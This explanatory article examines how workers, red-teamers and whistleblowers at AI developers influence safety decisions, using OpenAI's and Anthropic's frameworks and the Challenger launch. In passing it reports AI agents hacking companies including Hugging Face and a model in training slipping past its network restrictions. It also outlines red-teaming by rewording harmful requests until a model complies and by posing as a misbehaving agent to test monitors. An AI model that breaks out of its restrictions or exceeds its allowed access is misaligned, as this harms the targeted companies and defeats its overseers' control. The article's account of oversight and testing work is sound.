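# Worker participation in safety decisions at AI developers, including red-teamers and whistleblowers

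## Who the workers are and which safety decisions are at stake

Workers participate in an AI developer's safety decisions when they can change those decisions before they are final. If managers ask workers for their views but keep the whole decision to themselves, that is consultation. A safety decision is a choice about whether and how to train, test, restrict, release, pause or withdraw a model because of the harm it could do. The subject mostly concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The workers are the people who build and test these companies' AI systems, including employees, contractors and staff supplied by other firms.

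Frontier developers usually make these decisions under a safety framework, a published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Much of the evidence comes from red-teaming, or trying to make a system behave harmfully so that the developer finds its faults before anyone exploits them. A red-teamer might pose as a user who wants to build a biological weapon, reword the request until the model answers, and record what worked. Other red-teamers attack the safeguards around a model, for instance by acting as a misbehaving AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own over a long period) to see whether the monitoring catches it.

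The formal arrangements are only a few years old. In December 2023, OpenAI adopted its first framework and set up a Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Public attention rose sharply in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked into several companies, most seriously Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators more access. By October, the company was in a public dispute with three safety researchers it had dismissed, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

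### The groups of workers and what they risk

Safety researchers measure what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developer intends. OpenAI's (2025) update on its voluntary commitments for the Paris AI summit described a preparedness team that forecasts and quantifies dangerous capabilities, research teams that work on aligning models with human intent, and platform safety teams that monitor models in use and share what they learn with the other teams. People in these jobs read test results well before a release and hear the arguments over what the results mean.

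The three researchers OpenAI dismissed, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, held jobs of this kind, and two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face hack. OpenAI says they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. They call that a pretext and say the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outside researchers. Korbak said his dismissal concerned the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no further detail, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), and the researchers' version rests largely on their own letter and posts, so neither account is proven. On either account, safety researchers whose job includes sharing material with outsiders risk being accused of sharing too much.

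Engineers who train models see the training data, the rewards that shape a model's behaviour and the logs of runs in progress. They may notice a model getting round a restriction before formal testing begins. Engineers are normally paid partly in shares that they come to own over several years, and those who leave early usually forfeit the rest. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock-market listings. An engineer who argues for a delay may therefore be putting the value of their own shares at risk, even if nobody at the company has threatened them. A worker on an employer-sponsored visa who loses the job can also lose the right to stay in the country.

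Staff red-teamers know how a model failed and, if they get to retest it, whether the fix worked. They may not learn why managers accepted a remaining fault. As employees, they risk their salary and shares, as the engineers do. They can also be penalized in less visible ways, such as being left out of the next test or the meeting where colleagues discuss the results.

Contractors test models too, and many more of them rate outputs, scoring or comparing answers so that the developer can train on the scores. Before launching GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who spoke 45 languages in total, according to the company's account in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. They had access for several months to snapshots of the model from different stages of training. Testers with such access can see when a fault persists from one snapshot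 to the next, whereas raters typically see a long stream of single answers and little of what the developer does with the scores. Both groups risk losing their next contract, which a company can decline to offer without dismissing anyone or giving a reason.

Former employees get no new inside information, so what they know goes out of date. They no longer have a manager to fear, but contracts can still restrict them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned because he would not sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that Kokotajlo was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind behind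 the "Right to Warn" open letter of June 2024.

Seniority does not protect workers either. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said her objections played no part in the firing and that she had discriminated against a male employee. She denies discriminating. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger legal protection, point out that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation. Colleagues inside the company also can't rule retaliation out.

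### One model from training run to release

OpenAI's Astra, which the company prepared for release in the summer of 2026, went through most of the decisions at stake within about two months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the formal roles. The chief executive or his delegate appoints company leaders to the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms. The group makes recommendations to the chief executive or his delegate, who makes the decision. He can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A committee of the board reviews decisions, and the board can reverse them.

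| Decision | What workers supply | Who normally decides at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a training run | Forecasts of what the model may be able to do; secure training environments | Research leaders and executives; the advisory group comes in when forecasts point to severe risk |
| Judging whether a capability threshold is reached | Test results, collected in a Capabilities Report | The Safety Advisory Group makes the finding and recommends next steps to the chief executive |
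| Accepting safeguards | Red-team attacks and a Safeguards Report on the risk that remains | The advisory group assesses; the chief executive or his delegate accepts the remaining risk |
| Releasing | The evidence above, plus proposed limits on access | The chief executive or his delegate; the board can reverse |
| Pausing after an incident | Alerts and analysis of what went wrong | Safety, security and research teams for a single activity; company leadership for a whole programme |

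No row lists ordinary employees or contractors as having a vote on release. They write the reports, and the decision depends on what they include and whether anyone above them acts on it. This division of roles may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

The start of a run is the least formal of these steps. OpenAI's 2025 framework mainly covers models that the company is about to deploy, and it covers a model still in development only when forecasts suggest that the model could already be dangerous at that stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase of training in which a model improves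 by earning rewards. Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a vast body of data, by six weeks for its new frontier models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, adds that Anthropic said the delay was unrelated to any safety incident.

Astra was being trained when the Hugging Face hack came to light. Astra had no part in the hack, but OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and held back larger reinforcement learning runs for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two main reasons, the hack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Under the framework, a model is at that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected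 systems without human help.

Deciding whether Astra met that definition took judgement as well as measurement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known software flaws. OpenAI's staff worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination, so they built a new test from 20 flaws in a browser component that had become public more recently. Astra did well on that test too and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the underlying machine. On 1 September OpenAI declared that Astra had met the threshold. Staff who know a test well can question a high score, as they did here, and can also recognise when a low score comes from a weak test.

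OpenAI also had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests that testers had disguised or manipulated, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Roughly one attempt in twelve still got past the model, though separate filters and monitoring were in place behind it. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm but sets no general numerical threshold, so two competent people could disagree about the same results. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient, restarted the large training run on 28 August, and planned a release that would at first give the advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers.

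AI developers also use models internally before releasing them to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 post, treats internal deployment as a separate stage between research and external release. During this stage, employees can let a model use the wider internet and the company's messages and code, according to IT之家's summary of the post, *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Workers are the only people outside management who can routinely observe this stage.

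A pause can stop a single activity or a whole programme. When OpenAI's monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to stop the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. This is the only point in the sequence where staff have a duty to act on their own uncertainty. Stopping a whole programme is a far larger step, which OpenAI took again after a model in training slipped past its network restrictions on 20 September. IT之家 reports that this stop lasted 11 days.

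Another company can consider a similar danger and decide to continue. Axios reported that Anthropic said in August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Anthropic had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities exceeded its ability to control them, but withdrew that commitment in February 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

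### What outsiders cannot see

Almost everything in Astra's story comes from OpenAI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) write in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, that most of what the public learns about developers' practices is what the developers deliberately disclose, voluntarily or because a rule requires it. They cite a 2024 index that scored 14 major developers on public transparency. The average was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about what the company does to reduce them. Those scores are two years old, and OpenAI's account of Astra is detailed by comparison, but the company still chose what to include.

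Governments can be in much the same position. The White House knew of OpenAI's plan to delay Astra because the company "voluntarily informed" it, an official told Axios. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including the Hugging Face hack, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested the number yet. If it is even roughly right, people inside the company knew of many failures that outsiders could not count.

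Disagreement is even harder to see from outside. OpenAI's framework lets employees request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, except for highly sensitive material. The company promises to publish the scope of testing, the evaluation results and its reasons for deploying, but not the recommendation. An employee could therefore find out that the chief executive had overruled the group when the public might not.

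Bommasani and colleagues add that a dangerous act may not break any law, for example when a company releases a model without following its own safety policy. A regulator that looks only for legal violations could miss this, but a worker who knows both the policy and what happened can compare the two.

The same paper argues that developers alone can't fully understand the risks of their models, and that outside evaluators bring far greater numbers, more varied backgrounds and independence. A researcher in the laboratory may never meet the people a model harms once it is in use. Outside evaluators still depend on workers' knowledge, however. Apollo Research, one of four organisations to which OpenAI granted access in November 2026, can publish findings based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. If OpenAI declines to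 confirm a finding, Apollo can disclose that it declined. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes these terms and considers the access weaker than what Altman had promised.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for the choices facing a worker who knows of a danger come from *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman's study of how people respond when a firm or other organisation deteriorates. Exit means leaving, and voice means staying in some relation to the organisation and trying to change it. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave. Hirschman thought that it often leaves time for voice to work, but loyalty can also keep people quiet.

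Participation is a form of voice in which workers have a place in the decision before it is final. Reporting a concern through the company's formal internal channel is also voice, but the worker has to start the process and often does so after managers have made up their minds. A whistleblower is a current or former worker who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the company. Going to a regulator or the press is voice too, and the worker may keep the job while doing it, at least for a time. Resignation is exit, which some people combine with voice, as the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon did when he resigned in September 2026 with a public warning about AI.

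Hirschman saw that exit (leaving) and voice (speaking up) affect each other. A credible threat to leave makes managers listen, but the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and the organisation then loses its best critics. A researcher who leaves an AI developer can also no longer see the next model's test results. A non-disparagement agreement makes this worse by barring the researcher from criticising the company after leaving. Contractors have little influence through either exit or voice. A company that can replace a rater within days has little to fear from that rater's departure, and a rater who never learns who makes the decisions doesn't know whom to persuade.

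## Telling real participation from consultation without effect

Voice, in Hirschman's sense, covers everything from answering a staff survey to stopping a release. Its effect depends on what managers must do in response. Outsiders find this effect hard to judge because a meeting that could still change a decision looks much like one held after managers have decided.

### Degrees of influence

Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, used a ladder of eight rungs to sort the ways American officials involved poor residents in federal programmes such as urban renewal. The bottom two are manipulation and therapy, where officials set up committees to win residents' support or treat their complaints as a fault in the residents. Arnstein called the next three (informing, consultation and placation) tokenism, because officials still decide everything. Placation means giving a few hand-picked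 residents seats on a board where others can outvote them. On the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control), residents can negotiate, hold most of the seats or run the programme themselves.

Arnstein's example of misused consultation is a meeting in New Haven, Connecticut. An official asked 300 residents to raise their hands for or against each part of a plan, such as a health clinic. The residents had not helped write the plan, but the official told them that this was participation in planning. Arnstein called such exercises "window-dressing", and a union at Google DeepMind has similarly complained of "box-ticking".

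But consultation can change a plan. In Denver, planners wanted to offer consumer education to residents who paid high prices in local shops. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed their welfare cheques, so the planners agreed to set up new sources of credit instead. The Denver residents got a better result than the New Haven residents, though they had no more formal power. They were lucky that the planners listened, and would have had no remedy otherwise.

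EU law gives consultation a stronger meaning than Arnstein did. *Directive 2002/14/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2002) defines information as data that an employer passes to employees' representatives so that they can examine a subject. It defines consultation as an "exchange of views and establishment of dialogue" between the representatives and the employer. The representatives must be able to meet the employer, give an opinion and get a reasoned response. On decisions likely to substantially change work organisation or contracts, the employer must also consult "with a view to reaching an agreement", but doesn't have to reach one.

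These rights apply in firms with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20, whichever threshold the country chooses. They cover the firm's economic situation, jobs and the organisation of work, but not the safety of its products. An AI developer might therefore have to consult its European staff about moving its red-teaming to an outside contractor, but the directive gives them no say over releasing the model the red-teamers had tested.

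Some workers decide jointly with their employer. German works councils, elected by a workplace's staff, share decisions on matters such as working hours and leave (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026, *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*). A veto, the highest of the five degrees below, lets workers stop a decision on their own.

| Degree | What workers can count on | What management can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
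| Being informed | Facts about the decision | Decide without hearing a reply | OpenAI employees who request a summary of test results |
| Being consulted | A chance to give their views | Ignore the views and give no explanation | The New Haven meeting |
| Being owed a reasoned answer | A response to their opinion, with reasons | Go ahead after explaining why | Employees' representatives under the EU directive |
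| Deciding jointly | No decision without their agreement, or a set way of breaking a deadlock | Propose and negotiate | German works councils on working hours |
| Holding a veto | The power to stop the decision | Change the proposal and try again | Philadelphia residents, who could hold back city plans until officials had settled differences with them |

Even the Philadelphia veto had limits, since the city council kept the final say over the whole plan. The residents had more than $20,000 a month to hire their own planners, so they could judge what they were vetoing. Arnstein admitted that real life might have 150 rungs with less clear distinctions between them, and one company can use several degrees of participation at once. OpenAI merely informs ordinary employees about a release, but its safety staff must sometimes halt a single activity themselves.

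A right to a reasoned answer leaves the decision with management, but it can still amount to participation, because managers who have to explain themselves may discover that they have no good explanation. The answer can only have this effect if it comes before the release, while the decision is still open.

### Six conditions to test

A company can grant workers a formal right and still make it useless, for example by calling the meeting too late. Six conditions, drawn from Arnstein's cases and the directive, help show whether workers' views could have affected the decision.

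**Workers hear about a decision before it is final.** The European Union's directive requires employers to give information early enough for worker representatives to study it and prepare. Without early notice, testers at an AI developer might be asked for comments after the sales team has promised customers a launch date. The discussion then tends to be about how to release the model rather than whether to release it. It helps to ask what would have happened if everyone in the room had objected.

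**Participants see the underlying evidence, including the options.** Arnstein describes surveys in which poor mothers asked mainly for small playgrounds, without knowing that a free health insurance plan was also possible. At an AI developer, the equivalent would be a summary that lists a model as having passed its tests but omits the failed attempts, the time testers had and the safeguards that managers rejected as too expensive. Evidence is also of little use to people who can't interpret it. Residents in Providence, Rhode Island, questioned a plan to put four of six playgrounds in the white part of a half-black neighbourhood, then accepted it after a technical explanation that most of them clearly did not follow.

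**Workers choose their own representatives.** An executive who picks the workers' representative can pick someone else next time. Colleagues may learn what their representative said only after the meeting, and they cannot replace one who never passes on their objections.

**They receive written reasons.** The directive requires reasons, but not in writing. Putting them in writing lets people check them later. Suppose managers accept a known fault because a separate filter should catch it. If the filter then fails a test, anyone with the document can see that the reason for release no longer holds. Without written reasons, workers get a message thanking them for their concerns and announcing that the launch will go ahead.

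**Workers can take an objection past the manager concerned.** A manager whose bonus or reputation depends on a launch shouldn't decide whether an objection to it goes higher. If the only route is through that manager, the board may never hear about a dispute that everyone on the team knows about.

**The company can't punish workers for taking part.** The directive requires protection for employees' representatives in carrying out their duties. A lack of protection is the hardest failure to spot, because people stop objecting and the minutes record full agreement.

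These conditions don't give workers the power to decide, and no experiment has tested them as a set. They are useful for finding where a warning got lost.

### The Challenger teleconference

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Managers listened to them, overruled them and launched. The shuttle broke apart soon after lift-off, and all seven crew members died. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned people on both sides of the argument, so readers can follow the warning almost hour by hour.

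The engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the boosters. Cold rubber is stiff, and a stiff ring might move into place too slowly to hold back the hot gas. Thiokol had calculated that the seals were at 53°F (12°C) on the coldest earlier flight. Forecasters expected an air temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at launch.

During a conference call, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers then asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again with a sketch and photographs. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers,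 including Lund, then decided, without polling the engineers, to recommend launching.

Timing was not the main problem. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare their charts, with the countdown already under way, but they spoke before the decision was final, and their objection briefly held up the launch.

The engineers' evidence was weaker than they wanted. NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern and he couldn't. He and Thompson had been trying since October to get data on how quickly the rubber sprang back. Hot gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, which seemed to contradict their concern about cold. NASA officials said they rejected the recommendation because the data "didn't hold together", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*. Boisjoly replied during the call that the damage had been much worse on the cold flight.

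The engineers had no representative. Lund presented their conclusions, but he was a company vice president, and his superior could ask him to think like a manager. Another Thiokol manager read NASA the company's reasons from a handwritten note. Boisjoly disagreed with some of them, did not help draft them and saw the final version only the next day.

The clearest failure was in escalation. Stanley Reinartz managed shuttle projects at NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters. His deputy, Judson Lovingood, had advised him to alert the programme manager one level up, but Reinartz told the Commission that he himself had decided not to. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, also knew of the concerns. According to the Los Angeles Times, he explained that the reporting chain did not require him to pass them on. The officials who approved the launch therefore didn't know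 that Thiokol had first advised against it in writing, or that its engineers still objected. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Stronger protection might have made little difference that night. Boisjoly said he stopped arguing when he couldn't get anybody to listen, and that he accepted management's right to hear an engineer and then decide. He believed he had done all he could. Workers who think this way may not see it as their place to look for a route to the next level, so they need one that is part of the normal procedure.

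The six conditions also don't cover who bears the burden of proof, a problem that Boisjoly and Lund both described. A readiness review normally requires people to show that a launch is safe. That evening the engineers had to prove that it was unsafe, and they could not prove that the seals would fail. An AI developer faces the same choice when test results are ambiguous, so its rules should state in advance which side has to prove its case.

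Hardy would not launch against Thiokol's advice, which gave the company something close to a veto. But its managers held that veto, and their most important customer was pressing them to give way. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could come under similar pressure, because the chief executive or his delegate chooses its members.

This case calls for some caution. The witnesses spoke after a disaster, when each had reasons to defend what he had done, and Lund and Mason remembered the managers' final discussion as calm and rational. Challenger is also famous because the engineers turned out to be right, and overruled warnings followed by a safe flight rarely lead to a public inquiry.

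### Evidence from factories and boardrooms

The best-known attempt to measure the effect of participation across many workplaces is by Reilly, Paci and Holl (1995), in *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries*. They used a 1990 survey of 432 private manufacturing sites in Britain to compare arrangements for managing safety. They estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees where management handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer where there was a joint safety committee and unions appointed all its employee members.

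Britain's safety authorities turned this into a claim that union representatives and joint committees were associated with "over 50% fewer injuries". *The Union Effect*, by the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, also relies on the study. But the original figures were not strong evidence for union appointment in particular, because workplaces whose committees had no union appointees had 4.9 fewer injuries per 1,000, nearly as large a reduction.

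A later study failed to replicate the result. Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, rebuilt the data as closely as they could, with 436 sites. They estimated 5.1 injuries per 1,000 under management alone and 4.5 with an all-union committee, a difference that was not statistically significant. They blamed the original model, which had 42 variables for 432 sites, with only 13 sites under some safety arrangements and even fewer in some industries. Small changes in the sample could therefore change the result substantially.

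In the 1990 data, the injury rate was 2.9 per 1,000 for all the joint arrangements combined and 3.4 for management alone, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a similar test on 288 sites from a 1998 survey, the difference was small and not statistically significant.

Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Workers in dangerous factories have more reason to join a union and demand a committee, so committees may be most common where injuries are most frequent. *Trade unions and industrial injury in Great Britain* (Litwin, 2000) found this pattern and concluded that unions then reduced injuries, though Nichols and colleagues criticised its statistical method. Representatives may also encourage people to report injuries that would otherwise go unrecorded. When Nichols and colleagues adjusted the 1998 data for the two-way relationship,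 they estimated 26 injuries per 1,000 with joint arrangements and 36 without. This was one positive result among many mixed ones, and they concluded only that safety should not be left to management alone and that the surveys couldn't show which form of participation works best.

Case studies give a better idea of why results vary so much. Walters, Nichols and colleagues (2005), in *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives*, studied five chemical firms and five construction sites for Britain's workplace safety regulator. They found that representatives need several kinds of support:

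- strong legal requirements and effective outside inspection
- senior managers who are committed to safety and to involving workers, and have the capacity to do both
- competent assessment of hazards
- representatives who are independent of management, have a union's support and keep in touch with the people they represent

Most of the ten workplaces lacked these conditions, although British law already required many of them. Among the chemical firms, those with more systematic safety management also consulted workers more and had better accident records. That is a correlation in five firms, and good management may explain all three. On the construction sites, subcontractors' employees repeatedly had less say than the main contractor's staff. The two sites with a union did better, partly because workers saw the representative as separate from management and trusted him.

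People from outside a workplace can also represent its workers. In 2003 the British regulator tried sending union-appointed safety advisers into organisations without unions, and according to the TUC, more than 75% of the employers said they had made changes as a result. The figure is self-reported, but the idea could suit raters and other contractors who have no colleagues present when a developer makes its decisions.

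Company boards are much higher in the hierarchy, and the evidence about them is better. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2019) uses a change in German law. Stock corporations founded before 10 August 1994 had to keep giving a third of their supervisory board seats to workers' representatives, while newer ones did not unless they grew past 500 employees. The paper compares otherwise similar companies founded within two years of that date. Worker representation raised wages by an estimated 0.4% to 2.3%, too little to distinguish from zero, and the main comparisons ruled out an effect above about 4%. It did not reduce investment, as some economists had predicted, and may have increased it.

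These results are about pay and capital and can't show whether workers on a board make products safer. They suggest that a minority of seats changes less than supporters hope and opponents fear. Jäger and Schoefer point out that shareholders can always outvote the workers. They add that many European workplaces already involve workers informally, and that other institutions may already deal with the problems that board seats could solve. In Finland, where firms and workers negotiate their own arrangements, a 1991 law led to more information sharing and a softer form of influence, and productivity rose. Workers can apparently help a firm by sharing information, even when they have little power to overrule anyone.

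### What carries over to AI developers

The warnings about weak arrangements carry over best to AI developers. A rater who works for a supplier, like a subcontractor's employee on a building site, has a different employer from the people who run the safety meeting. Managers at AI developers also work to deadlines, as NASA's managers did. If safety committees in chemical plants needed outside inspectors and legal backing to work well, an AI developer's voluntary committee probably needs them too.

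The size of any benefit from worker participation in factories can't be assumed to be the same at AI developers. Factory workers are the people who get hurt, so they have a direct interest in safety and usually know when something has gone wrong. The people at risk from an AI model are mostly members of the public, and staff who own shares may gain from an early release. An engineer also can't ask the future victims of a cyberattack about the harm, the way a factory safety representative can ask colleagues about their injuries.

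There is also far less accident data for AI developers. A reliable effect was hard to find in the British studies, even though they covered hundreds of workplaces and used a standard record of injuries. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the worst harms they worry about are rare or have never happened. Comparing accident rates between developers with and without worker participation would therefore prove almost nothing for years. An increase in reported incidents could even be a good sign, if people have become more willing to report them. So an arrangement has to be judged by whether it changed particular decisions.

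### Objections to giving workers influence

**Workers do not represent the public.** The public did not elect an AI company's engineers, whose views and incomes may be far from typical. Participants can be unrepresentative even when officials set out to involve the people affected. Arnstein cites a government study which found that the residents who took part in one anti-poverty programme were more typical of the upwardly mobile working class than of the unemployed or the very poor. A company could also present its staff's approval as the public's, just as officials in Arnstein's cases used neighbourhood committees to prove that ordinary people supported them.

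Workers don't gain a mandate from the fact, often raised in reply, that the public didn't elect the executives either. Their better claim is that they know things which executives, regulators and the public need to know. This claim supports all six conditions, and it supports a power to halt something until others have examined the danger. It does not justify giving workers the final decision on how much risk the public should bear. Someone who answers to the public should make that decision, and workers can make sure that whoever makes it has the evidence.

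**Participation slows decisions down.** A developer may lose customers to a rival while its staff discuss a test result, and some security incidents need a response within minutes. The European Union's directive aims to minimize the burden on firms. It lets employers withhold information or skip consultation in specific cases where informing or consulting staff would seriously harm the business, though a court or an authority can review that decision.

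The German and Finnish evidence suggests that worker representation is not very expensive for companies. Jäger and Schoefer report that companies don't appear to stay just below the size at which representation becomes compulsory, as they might if it were. But they did not measure how long product decisions took. Deadlines could limit the delay, giving representatives a day to respond to a release proposal and managers a day to answer. In an emergency, staff can act first and discuss it afterwards. Some delay will remain, and sometimes workers are asking for a delay. NASA's managers would have lost time by waiting for warmer weather, but that loss was small compared with the loss of the crew.

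**Workers may be wrong.** Boisjoly had incomplete data, and one earlier flight seemed to contradict him. An engineer at an AI developer may mistake a fault in a test for a dangerous ability of the model. If any worker could block a release permanently, a single error could be very expensive, and managers would have good reason to resist the arrangement.

The risk that a worker is wrong is a much stronger argument against a permanent veto than against a right to a reasoned answer, because the latter still lets managers go ahead if they can explain why the worker is mistaken. Managers make mistakes too, and a written exchange gives both sides a chance to find errors before the release. It also leaves a record, which can show a company over several releases whose warnings tend to be right. Thiokol's engineers could not estimate how likely the seals were to fail, but they could point out that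 nobody had flown in such cold before, and the managers had no test at that temperature to rebut them.

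## Giving workers a place in training and release decisions

Workers can expect a written answer to an objection only if the company's rules require a specific person to give one. The safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic both leave the final decision to executives, but they differ in what the board receives and how much other staff can see.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group reads the test results before making a recommendation. It can find that a model has or has not crossed a capability threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", meaning extra evidence such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study. It then reads the report on safeguards and can recommend release, ask for more testing, or propose stricter conditions. Under the framework, the group should keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

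The chief executive or his delegate also appoints the group's chair, who makes any final decision the group needs. A member can therefore persuade most colleagues and still be overruled. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require it to record dissenting members' views.

The framework does not name the members. In April 2025 the newsletter Obsolete reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, was the chair. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former employee complained that safety procedures had been "very siloed" and that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept those promises. This is one anonymous account of the period before the current framework.

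Employees' right to request a summary partly answers that complaint. But to request one, they need to know that a review is under way, and the summary may omit the failed run that worries them. The framework sets no deadline for supplying the summary and gives employees no right to comment on it before the decision. A researcher could use the summary to check whether a warning reached the decision-makers, but might find out only after the release.

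OpenAI can also change the rules while it is applying them. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and had to halt further development until it had specified safeguards for that level. Constantin reported the rewrite two weeks before OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level. The advisory group reviews proposed changes to the framework, but its recommendations on them go to the same executives as its other recommendations.

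A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers the company's duties under California and EU law. Its list of who may propose updates includes the advisory group, several department heads and the executives, but not ordinary staff. Major updates go to the board's Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

In November 2026, OpenAI said that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It wrote that these determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so if that wording is exact, some may never reach the group.

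### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, organises decisions around Risk Reports. These assess the danger from the company's current models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that danger. In-house experts write a draft, and the company asks staff to point out weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence. Staff comments go with the report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about training and release.

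They must then send the report, their decision and the staff comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the company's directors. Objections can therefore go beyond the manager concerned without anyone making a complaint. OpenAI's employees can report a suspected breach of the framework, or a problem with how the company applies it, but staff comments do not automatically go to the board under that framework.

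From a worker's point of view, Anthropic's procedure is weak because nobody has to answer the comments and the board normally receives them after the executives have decided. The exception is when a decision relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. In that case, the board and the Trust must both approve the report. OpenAI's framework also lets the company adjust its safeguards when a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. The framework sets conditions, including a public acknowledgement, but requires no extra approval.

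A researcher who objects to a particular launch may also have no Risk Report to comment on, because the reports come out every three to six months and a new model may come out between them. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if that model is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, but the policy describes the staff comment procedure only for Risk Reports.

Version 3.4 also narrowed access to the unredacted report, which Anthropic had previously promised to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic now promises it to at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version to the rest. The company says this is because some of the information is highly sensitive and its workforce is growing. Both reasons are plausible, but employees who see only the redacted version can't tell whether the missing passages would have changed their minds.

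*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's Risk Reports as valuable for transparency but still largely reliant on self-reporting. Comments from informed staff are one of the few checks on such a report before it reaches the people who approve it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, with comments from staff |
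| Who decides | Chief executive or his delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can overrule | The board | The policy names no one, but the board and Trust must approve some reports |
| What the board sees | The process, and any reports it asks for | The report, the decision and the staff comments |
| What other staff see | A summary, on request | A minimally redacted report; at least 200 people get all of it |
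| Who approves new rules | Chief executive or his delegate, with board oversight | The board, after consulting the Trust |

### Google DeepMind and the other developers

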